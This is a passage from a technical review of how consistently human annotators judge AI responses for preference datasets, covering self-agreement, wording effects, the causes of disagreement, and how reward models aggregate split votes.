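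Neither figure measures only self-contradiction. In 70 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompts matched but the responses differed, so people may have had good reason to score them differently. An appendix gives a rate of 55% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, based on nearly 44,000 pairs. That rate probably differs because the larger pool includes many more pairs of different responses to one prompt. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers' own analysis found that four of them differ in harmfulness. In one pair, for instance, one prompt is about how a school records grades and the other is about what personal details the school keeps on its students.

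Requiring the same prompt, response and model reduced the PRISM set to 44 exact repeats, which the researchers classified by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact, such as not reading the response | 4 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% |

All 44 cases were included because their scores differed by at least 15 points. The 57% is therefore a share of large contradictions and doesn't mean that 57% of ratings are non-attitudes. Converting it to a rate would require the number of exact repeats with similar scores, which the paper doesn't report.

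The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and they take this as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But they classified a case as a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about such content.

### Wording and majority judgments

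The three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning provide a better test of the effect of wording. The same annotator's scores for the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

| Topic of the two prompts | Average harm scores | Annotators more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
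| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding the safety systems of a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The security and reactor prompts produced similar numbers of large individual differences. The changes on the security prompts went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, but the average on the reactor prompts fell by 15 points. Collecting more ratings of either reactor version would make its score more precise but wouldn't remove that difference. A single researcher judged the two reactor prompts equivalent, which is debatable. One is a request for a rapid increase in reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other is a request for maximum power with the automatic shutdown suppressed.

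A follow-up survey on wording had only 15 participants, and two of them (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points. The reported average shift of 17.7 points is hard to reconcile with so few large changes.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency within groups of prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or child harm, rather than across repeated items. For each annotator, they divided the variance of scores within a theme by the variance expected in random groups of that person's scores. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from serious prompts within a theme could therefore have a high ratio and count as inconsistent.

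Annotators with low ratios rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes judgments more lenient. The two groups may instead have different standards, with the stricter group rating nearly every prompt in a theme as harmful. In that case, dropping the "inconsistent" half would remove a point of view rather than reduce noise.

The 18.6% is also hard to trace. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the majority changed on 17 prompts when the researchers used only the consistent half of the annotators and on 11 when they used only the inconsistent half. If the 18.6% combines these counts, removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority on only about 11% of prompts. Some of those changes might have occurred after removing any half of the annotators, and the paper doesn't report a comparison with random halves.

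### Can a richer noise model absorb this?

Defenders of current practice can reply that a richer version of Bradley–Terry would handle such inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone prefers A in 75% of contexts, training on this as a weak preference can be defensible. But they object that such models treat a weak preference, a missing preference and a reaction to wording as the same kind of variation.

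The reply works well for non-attitudes when the goal is to predict choices. If an annotator picks at random between two greetings, the right prediction is 50%, whether the person is torn or indifferent. A model that gives both greetings the same reward predicts 50%. The distinction matters more when a developer wants to know what people value or to tailor responses to each person.

The reply is weaker for constructed preferences. If every annotator sees the same wording, no noise model can separate the effect of the wording from the preference. Developers would have to collect judgments under several wordings, and then a fairly simple model might be enough. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency tends towards leniency and so isn't ordinary noise, but this argument is less convincing because it depends on the doubtful variance ratio.

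### Ratings that contradict rankings

Changing the question format can also change the answer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 crowdworkers rate individual responses from 1 to 7 and another 13 compare the same responses in pairs, with "equal" as an option. They combined three workers' judgments for each item, and for 500 pairs they checked whether the response with the higher rating also won the comparison.

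The two formats gave different results in 59.4% of pairs. In most of these, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both had a winner.

Different people did the ratings and the comparisons, so these figures don't measure anyone's inconsistency with themselves. The paper's data suggest that the change of people could explain much of the mismatch. Within the comparison format, a fourth worker agreed with the majority of three 62.7% of the time, counting half when only one side said "equal". Scoring the ratings against the comparisons by the same rule gives 63.1%. However, the second figure combines three judgments on each side, which should have raised agreement, so the format may still have had some effect.

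The format also changed whether one AI system looked better than another. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on AI-generated ratings and another on AI-generated comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with those of a reference model, the responses chosen by the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time and those chosen by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%. When people rated responses one at a time, the two did almost equally well. In one example, workers comparing responses favoured one for being dense, while workers rating it marked it down for that. If the formats bring out different criteria, adding more annotators to either won't make their results agree.

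More detailed scoring isn't necessarily more consistent. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of assessing quality, annotators judged quality better by comparing two outputs than by scoring one against a rubric, even though a comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes and a rubric score took 4.73.

### Lapses of attention

Some inconsistency may simply come from tired or careless annotators. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who pays attention with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Even an attentive annotator may give a different answer the second time, with probability δ/2. The expected self-agreement is then

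$$R = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

One proposal is to insert duplicate comparisons to monitor annotators, because an expert who disagrees with an annotator may just have different taste. On three of the four datasets examined, even an ideal expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels to tell a careful annotator from a somewhat careless one.

Self-agreement alone can't show whether an annotator is careless or undecided. If *R* is 68%, then η(1 − δ) is 0.36. This fits both an annotator who is attentive 36% of the time and never wavers, and one who is always attentive but changes their answer in 32% of repeats. The formula also assumes that attention can lapse only at the first showing. If it can lapse independently at both, η becomes η², and the annotator who never wavers must be attentive 60% of the time.

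Liu and colleagues also use the same δ for every comparison, although careful annotators presumably answer less consistently when two responses are close. A company using this method could mistake a careful annotator who received many close comparisons for a careless one.

Evidence from translation suggests that inattention doesn't fully explain noisy choices. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), raters choosing between human and machine translations missed only 6 of 168 deliberately bad items, yet agreement between them was low. Such checks catch raters who aren't reading at all, but may not catch those who read too quickly to notice a subtle difference.

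Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving each annotator at least 15 to 20 repeated items. That may catch someone who answers at random, but with 20 repeats and 70% self-agreement, the margin of error is about ±20 points. Estimating noise for a whole dataset is much easier, since 500 repeats spread over many annotators reduce the margin to about ±4 points.

Some measures of annotator quality do not separate inconsistency from differences in taste. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) presents software that scores annotators by combining self-agreement and agreement with others. If developers used such scores to weight preference data, a perfectly consistent annotator with unusual taste would get less weight.

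### Tasks with steadier answers

People are much more consistent on some text tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight annotators to rate the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three pairs again with the order reversed.

| Kind of similarity | Same score on repeat | Within one point, same annotator | Within one point, different annotators |
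|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% |

Annotators repeated their exact score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases. That is 67%, almost the same as the 68% in the memory study, but it indicates much steadier judgment, because repeating an exact score on a five-point scale is harder than choosing the same side again, and no score changed by more than a point. Different annotators were more than a point apart in about a fifth of cases, so much of their disagreement probably came from stable differences between them. But the repeats took place in the same session, sometimes only a dozen items after the original, so annotators may have remembered their scores.

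Annotators are also more consistent when the rules are clear. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and gave recurring phrases the same labels more than 99% of the time, even weeks or months apart. Sorting news articles by topic leaves more room for judgment. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person who relabelled articles had a self-agreement of about 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same kind of scale, 68% self-agreement in a balanced two-way choice is only 0.36. None of these tasks involves choosing the better response, so they can't supply the missing *R* for preference datasets, but they show that people don't always judge text as inconsistently as they did in the memory study.

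### What averaging removes

Averaging several votes on the same comparison reduces noise, but it matters whose votes they are. In the mixed case described earlier, a shared preference accounts for 40% of the variance in single choices, individual taste for 20% and occasion noise for 40%. Assuming independent votes, averaging changes these shares as follows:

| Votes on each comparison | Shared preference | Individual taste | Occasion noise |
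|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Ten from the same person | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| One from each of ten people | 87% | 4% | 9% |

Ten votes from one person show that person's preferences, including the unusual ones. If the votes come from ten people instead, their average shows what those people have in common but hides their differences along with the noise.

Averages can therefore be very reliable even when individual choices are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, split its human judgments into random halves and estimated people's preferences about ad placement from each. The reliability was 0.975 when the ads carried a label and 0.966 when they didn't. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion datasets, explains that this kind of reliability tends to rise with the number of annotations, while agreement between annotators doesn't depend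 on it. A value near 1 is thus weak evidence that one person would repeat a choice.

Averaging can't remove an effect that pushes everyone the same way, like the wording of the reactor prompts. It also doesn't fully undo the effect of random answers. Suppose a response has a reward advantage of 2 over another and wins 88% of the time among attentive annotators. If annotators answer 20% of comparisons at random, it wins about 80% of the time. It still ranks first, but a reward model trained on these choices will learn an advantage of about 1.4, however many it is trained on.

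More training data won't remove noise from the residual either, as long as researchers test their models on single choices. To reduce the noise, they need several votes on each test comparison. In the mixed case, the attribute model explains 25% of the variance in single choices. The same predictions would explain 54% of the variance in the average vote of ten people.

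## Why annotators disagree on the same comparison

Two annotators may choose different responses because one of them made a mistake. But some comparisons divide people far more than others, often for reasons visible in the text, such as an ambiguous request or a choice between a long answer and a short one.

### Agreement across datasets

Researchers can study these splits in two datasets that have several annotators per pair. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of about 10,000 pairs on a five-point scale, from significantly preferring one response to significantly preferring the other, with a tie in the middle. In HelpSteer2, three to five crowdworkers rated each response from 1 to 5, and researchers infer a preference from the difference between the two responses' ratings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual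 judgments behind both datasets. Previously, only the combined judgments were public.

| Dataset | Who was compared | Agreement figure | With chance set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Training contractors | 72.6% of choices | 0.45 |
| HelpSteer2 | Crowdworkers | Weighted κ of 0.389 | 0.39 |
| MultiPref | Crowdworkers and experts | Weighted κ of 0.268 | 0.27 |
| HH-RLHF | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% of choices | 0.26 |
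| TASTE | Professional designers | 57.6% of choices | 0.15 |

Coin flips would produce 50% agreement and a κ of 0, so an agreement rate of 63% is not much better than a κ of 0.27. For the datasets with percentages, the last column converts the agreement rate *A* to 2*A* − 1, which assumes that both sides win equally often.

Even in that column, the figures don't measure quite the same thing. The κ for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 takes strength of preference into account:

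$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between two answers to the same pair}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

Two annotators who prefer the same response, one slightly and one significantly, are one point apart, which adds 1 to the top of the fraction. A forced choice would count them as agreeing fully. Significant preferences in opposite directions are four points apart and add 16. If strength of preference follows a bell curve, a weighted κ of 0.268 corresponds to forced-choice agreement of about 59%, and 0.389 to about 63%. MultiPref's annotators may therefore agree less than the HH-RLHF figure suggests, although the two figures look identical in the table.

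Ties cause a similar problem for raw percentages. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts in MultiPref disagreed 50.1% of the time. In a forced choice between two responses, that would be no better than coin flips. But if a fifth of the answers were ties and the rest favoured one side by 1.78 to 1, as MultiPref's labels do, annotators answering at random in those proportions would agree only 39% of the time, compared with the experts' 49.9%. Agreement calculated from HelpSteer2's standard release would also be too high, because the release leaves out samples with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues put those samples back.

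### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This applies to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's annotators rate responses separately and often give both the same score, which counts as a tie, so the gap doesn't show that MultiPref's annotators have more varied tastes. The share of diverging pairs also depends on how many annotators judge each pair. If the population splits 80 to 20 on every pair, two annotators will disagree on 32% of pairs, while a group of four will have at least one disagreement on 59%.

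The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check the scheme. A pair could have several causes.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
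| Style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Two levels of detail on Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
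| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of challenging a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and invented facts | Two different algorithms for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

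Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. The figures for refusals depend heavily on the prompts, and some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection meant to provoke harmful replies. Because there are so few pairs, a frequency such as 38% has a margin of error of at least ten points.

Zhang and colleagues' labels show that most diverging pairs contain something that reasonable people could disagree about, but they don't establish the researchers' conclusion that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Responses also differ in length and format when annotators agree, and the researchers labelled only diverging pairs, so they can't show that these differences make disagreement more likely. The labels also can't identify careless or wavering choices, which leave no trace in the text. In the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward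 Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their choices, so even two people with identical preferences would disagree on about a third of such pairs.

Annotators may also make errors because they don't read the whole response. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read and found that they often skipped the end of a response, especially one they rejected. But reading less of a response was not associated with more disagreement.

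The causes can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and points out that people with different backgrounds can interpret ambiguous language differently. People may interpret the request to act as a database server differently for this reason.

### Judging one criterion at a time

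If annotators disagree about which response is better because they care about different qualities, they should agree more when asked about only one quality. The TASTE dataset can test this because each of its two panels of designers gave an overall preference and judged several narrower criteria that designers had helped to choose. Zhu and colleagues report agreement as Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs on which two designers agree minus the share on which they disagree. The table converts τ to an agreement rate.

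| Criterion | Panel | Agreement between two designers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Aesthetics | 58.0% |
| Mood and tone | Aesthetics | 57.4% |
| Visual hierarchy | Aesthetics | 56.4% |
| Typographic craft | Aesthetics | 56.0% |
| Colour harmony | Aesthetics | 55.2% |
| Overall preference | Match to description | 58.2% |
| Requested text rendered correctly | Match to description | 61.2% |
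| Spatial accuracy | Match to description | 59.1% |
| Colour accuracy | Match to description | 57.2% |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly ±2 points. In the aesthetics panel, naming a criterion didn't increase agreement. In the other panel, only the question about the requested text produced clearly more agreement than overall preference, and two designers still disagreed on 39% of pairs on that question. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues put other datasets into the same format. By the same conversion, agreement on preferences was 57% for kinds of sushi, 61% for films and 65% for photo-style AI images.

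Some of this disagreement may come from the forced choice. Designers had to pick one image even when both rendered the text perfectly, and may have picked at random. Narrow criteria probably produce more of these ties than overall preference does, which would hide any gain in agreement from naming the criterion. Each criterion also had its own set of 80 prompts, so differences between prompts could have affected how agreement compared across criteria.

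The network trained on these choices was 61.1% accurate overall, close to the corrected ceiling for one designer. But it was only 65.3% accurate on pairs where all five designers agreed. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so most of the unanimous pairs should reflect a real shared preference. The network therefore missed much of what the designers agreed on, even though the criterion was named.

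In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared stories by leading AI models, both overall and on separate qualities such as narrative clarity and emotional immediacy. They agreed on the overall choice barely more than half the time. Yet for six of the seven annotators, the choice on one quality matched the overall choice with a κ between 0.47 and 0.83, and that quality differed from person to person. The paper takes this as evidence that the annotators had coherent strategies and weren't answering at random. Independent random answers wouldn't produce such high values, but an annotator who picked a favourite story arbitrarily and then marked it higher on the same quality each time would also have a high κ. To rule this out, annotators would need to judge the same pairs again.

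### Experts with different standards

People can also apply a criterion consistently but disagree about what it means. Suppose half the annotators take "helpful" to mean informative, the other half take it to mean emotionally supportive, and the two readings favour different responses in 40% of pairs. Each annotator would make the same choice if shown a pair again. Two annotators would always agree if they shared a reading and would agree 60% of the time if they didn't, so average agreement would be 80%. All the disagreement would be on the pairs where the readings conflict. Defining "helpful" would remove the even split on those pairs, while adding annotators would only confirm it.

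*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports similar disagreement among psychiatrists. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, which here estimates the share of variance in ratings due to real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response explained the AI's limits) to 0.295 for active listening.

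In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat. Expert C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

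The ratings give weaker support for these distinct frameworks than Jafari and colleagues suggest. They point out that when A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, so A's rating hardly helps to predict C's. They also interpret C's high average of 4.73 for severity of harm as a sign that C considered the responses especially dangerous. But they state that 5 is the best score on every scale. If that applies to the harm scales too, C found the responses less dangerous than any other annotator did, and the ratings don't show that C was consistently strict.

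Much of this disagreement would also disappear in a preference comparison, where differences in strictness cancel out, as in the emoji study. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found such differences in aesthetic judgments. When annotators rated items one at a time, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.71 to 0.87 when based on ratings, and at 0.78 to 0.92 when based on pairwise choices.

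C's rule about disclaimers would still matter whenever only one of two responses contained a disclaimer. Jafari and colleagues call such differences irreducible, but specifying in the instructions whether a disclaimer was required would have made the labels more consistent, though it wouldn't have settled which standard is better for patients. Since each psychiatrist rated each response only once, we can't tell from the study how much of the disagreement would recur if they rated the responses again.

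The psychiatrists disagreed more where mistakes could be most serious. Ratings differed from their average by 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for those about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues emphasize suicide and self-harm, but the psychiatrists disagreed just as much about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations as about those concerning suicide.

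### What a single reward does with a split vote

A reward model could in principle give each response in a divisive pair close to a 50% chance of being preferred. To test whether standard models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on either each pair's majority label or every individual label, then measured how strongly the models favoured one response in new pairs.

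| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Majority called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |

The figures are the average probability the model gave to the response it favoured. On MultiPref, the models were about as confident on pairs where annotators' preferences diverged as on pairs where nobody dissented. Training on all the labels made them less confident overall but hardly better at telling these two kinds of pair apart. Similarly, a language model used as a judge named a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs without dissent and 73.8% of the diverging ones.

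Zhang and colleagues think models treat pairs that divide annotators like pairs they agree on because the models learn only one side's preference. But if annotators split at random, nothing in the text distinguishes a pair with a 4–0 vote from one with a 3–1 vote, and even a perfect model would treat them alike. To test whether the splits are predictable, the researchers trained a model to give each response a mean reward and a spread, using the full range of answers from "significantly better" to "tie". This model identified diverging pairs with an AUC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the Bradley–Terry models. A model that predicted the distribution of ratings reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Some of the disagreement therefore follows a pattern in the text, but the scores are modest, so much of it may still be noise.

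The graded answers also help determine the size of the spread, which pairwise choices alone can't do, as Fang and colleagues pointed out. Zhang and colleagues count a reward gap below 0.5 as a tie and one above 1.5 as a significant preference. With these cutoffs, doubling every mean and spread would change the predicted number of ties, so the data can rule it out. Like Fang and colleagues' remedy, this works only if people mean the same thing by the labels.

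In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as an annotator's identity or reading of "helpful". They prove that when people disagree because of hidden context, ordinary preference learning combines their preferences into a single reward by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

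The reason is fairly simple. Training adjusts the rewards until no small change would make the recorded choices more probable. If annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, each response *a* then satisfies

$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

where the sums run over the other responses and *P*(*a* ≻ *b*) is the share of annotators who choose *a* over *b*. The right side is the Borda count. The left side is larger for responses with higher rewards, so the rewards must put the responses in the same order as the Borda count.

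The order of the rewards can contradict the majority. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a full answer, a cautious answer and a refusal. Suppose also that 60% of annotators rank them in that order, while 40% rank the cautious answer first and the full answer last. The full answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its count is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The cautious answer beats the full answer 40% of the time and the refusal every time, so its count is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The cautious answer therefore gets the highest reward, and the fitted model predicts that it will beat the full answer 58% of the time, although 60% of annotators prefer the full answer.

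Without the refusal in the data, the full answer wins again. The reward gap between two responses can therefore depend on what else annotators compared them with, even if nobody's preferences change. A win for the cautious answer isn't necessarily bad, since it is nobody's last choice. But a developer looking only at the rewards couldn't tell whether the cautious answer was a compromise or most people's favourite.

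Models also match human judgments less well on items that divide annotators. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and separate ratings of individual responses. Scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language-model judges correlated substantially less with people's average judgments on the items annotators disagreed about most, and also on responses of similar quality.

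Part of this drop is unavoidable. The most divisive pairs have average preferences close to zero, so their averages differ little from pair to pair. With 25 votes, a pair that splits the population evenly can easily come out at 60 to 40 by chance, and no model could predict in which direction. Splitting the annotators randomly in half and correlating the two halves' averages on the same pairs would show how far the correlation should fall even for a model that captured all shared preferences.

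Rankings of AI systems are less sensitive to these disagreements because they average over many pairs. According to *Whose Gold?*, MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts often disagreed about individual pairs but ranked the six AI models identically. Identical rankings are easier to get with only six models, however. On a leaderboard of ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking with a probability of 0.86.

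### Do split votes hide acceptable answers?

Annotators can disagree about which response is better even when they find both acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing a single winner discards responses that most people would accept. Their example is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so both years can be reasonable answers, but a forced choice makes people pick one.

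Chua and colleagues showed 20 Malaysian participants three AI responses to each prompt and let them accept as many as they liked. Three participants judged each of 107 prompts, most of them about contested matters such as language, religion and government. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three responses were each accepted by a majority of the three participants.

This figure needs a baseline. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 64.9%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, without regard to content, a response would have gained majority support 71.7% of the time, and 80.5% of prompts would have had at least two such responses. Other results are also close to what random acceptance would produce:

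| Result | Observed | Expected from random acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more majority-accepted responses | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Prompts with two or more unanimously accepted responses | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| Participant accepts more than one response to a prompt | 70.1% | 71.7% |
| Participant accepts all three responses | 26.5% | 27.3% |

The participants gave a written reason for each judgment, so they probably weren't answering at random. But the 79% follows from how often they accepted responses overall, so it isn't evidence that they agreed about which ones were acceptable.

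Chua and colleagues also report that choosing a single winner for each prompt made response A look dominant. A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although A and B had majority support about equally often and C only slightly less often. However, 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for first place, so much of A's lead could be an artifact of how the researchers broke those ties.

The idea may still be right, but this study couldn't test it directly because participants never chose between the responses. Someone can accept two answers and still strongly prefer one. A better test would ask the same annotators to compare two responses and label each as acceptable or not, much like the yes-or-no labels Fang and colleagues propose. If people on both sides of a split vote accept both responses, either would serve them reasonably well, but if each side rejects the other's choice, neither response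 will satisfy everyone.

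## Stable differences between individual annotators

Knowing who is choosing can help a model predict a split vote only if the annotators in the minority have stable preferences of their own. Researchers can test this without showing anyone the same comparison twice. They fit a model to some of a person's choices, use it to predict the rest, and compare the results with those of a model that ignores identity.

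Occasion noise doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next, so any real improvement the personal model makes on new comparisons must come from something stable. In the mixed case described earlier, perfect knowledge of every annotator would raise the maximum explained share from 40% to 60%. Real models learn people's tastes imperfectly, so their improvement tends to understate the effect of individual taste.

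Stable differences between annotators may reflect their prompts rather than their tastes. Chatbot users usually write their own prompts, and someone who mostly asks for recipes may favour lists because lists suit recipes. A person's past choices can also improve a model's predictions by providing information about what people generally like, if the model hasn't already learned it. To rule that out, researchers can substitute another person's choices and check whether the predictions get worse.

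### Personal weights in Community Alignment

Community Alignment records who made each choice, and some of its annotators made more than 200. Movva and colleagues used these records to find out which of their extracted features divide people. They fitted a random-slopes model, in which each annotator has a personal weight on a feature:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a}\, z_j + \gamma\, \ell), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim N(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

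Here *z<sub>j</sub>* is the value of feature *j* for the pair, in standard deviations, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β<sub>j,a</sub> is the weight that annotator *a* gives the feature. In the model, these weights follow a bell curve with mean β<sub>j</sub> and spread τ<sub>j</sub>. A large spread means that annotators differ widely in the weight they give the feature.

The researchers ran a separate regression for each annotator, then pooled the results. The separate estimates differ partly because each is based on a limited number of choices. Pooling accounts for this sampling error, so that it isn't mistaken for a difference in taste between annotators.

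| Feature | Mean weight | Spread | Annotators leaning against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative prose, not a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafted text in prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions, not ethical or systemic critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
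| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The last column follows from the bell curve and the rounded figures in the table. For prose, the result is close to the researchers' own estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. About two thirds of annotators have a weight on prose between −0.79 and +0.05, so some strongly favour lists and others hardly care. The row for outdoor activities shows that annotators can have opposite preferences about something that matters little to any of them.

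Movva and colleagues also split the annotators into two random halves and, within each half, ranked 31 features by how much annotators differed on them. The two rankings correlated at 0.77, so largely the same features divide different groups of people.

One study tested whether a person's weight on prose versus lists helps predict their new choices. It fitted a general model to the less active annotators, then gave each more active annotator a personal weight learned from up to 16 of their conversations. AUC on their remaining conversations rose by up to 1.1%, or about 0.01.

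A rough calculation explains why the gain is so small for such a visible taste. A typical pair differs on only about four of the 32 features, so the average feature can affect only about one comparison in eight. If pairs differ on prose versus lists about as often as on the average feature, and 18% of annotators go against the majority, a personal weight changes the predicted winner in only about 2% of comparisons (0.18 × 1/8). For most other annotators, it changes only the confidence of the prediction.

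The same point holds for explained variance. When the probability is near 50%, a change of 1 in the reward gap changes it by about 0.25, so a spread of τ = 0.42 in the gap produces a spread of about 0.105 in the probability. The square of 0.105 is about 0.011, which is 4.4% of the total variance of 0.25. In general, knowing everyone's exact weight on one feature adds at most about τ²/4 to the explained share.

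Sixteen conversations don't reveal the exact weight, either. If the comparisons are fairly close and each conversation supplies one, the fraction of the differences between people that *n* comparisons can recover is roughly

$$\frac{n}{n + 4/\tau^2}$$

With τ = 0.42 and *n* = 16, this is 41%, which reduces the 4.4% to 1.8%. That would raise AUC by about 0.015 from the features' 0.687 on this dataset, close to what Movva and colleagues found. A real and fairly strong preference for one kind of formatting should therefore produce only a small gain in AUC.

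Some of the other spreads in annotators' weights may reflect what people ask about. Responses that mentioned sustainability usually lost because it was irrelevant to the request, such as one for a formal event outfit. An annotator who often asks about the environment could have a different weight on sustainability without having different taste.

### Past choices, written profiles and demographics

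A model can learn about a person from past choices, from a description of the person's values, or from facts such as age and country. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared all three by measuring the usable information in each. They trained one model to predict ratings from the item alone and another from the item plus information about the annotator, then tested both on new annotators. A model's loss on a rating is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual answer, and usable information is the average reduction in loss:

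$$I = \text{loss}_{\text{item only}} - \text{loss}_{\text{item + annotator}}$$

Suppose the first model gives every actual answer a probability of 60%, a loss of 0.74 bits, and the second gives it 70%, a loss of 0.51 bits. The information about the annotator then provides about 0.22 bits per rating. This information is called "usable" because the measure counts only what this kind of model can use, so a relevant fact that the model can't use scores zero.

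For each of six datasets, Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's ratings and wrote a value profile, a short description of values that could explain those ratings. A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, then predicted the person's other ratings from the profile.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Ratings per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US opinion survey | 10,000 | about 73 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | about 43 |
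| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot replies | 160 | about 400 |
| ValuePrism | Moral judgments | 4,500 | about 44 |
| Habermas-Likert | UK opinions | 259 | about 12 |
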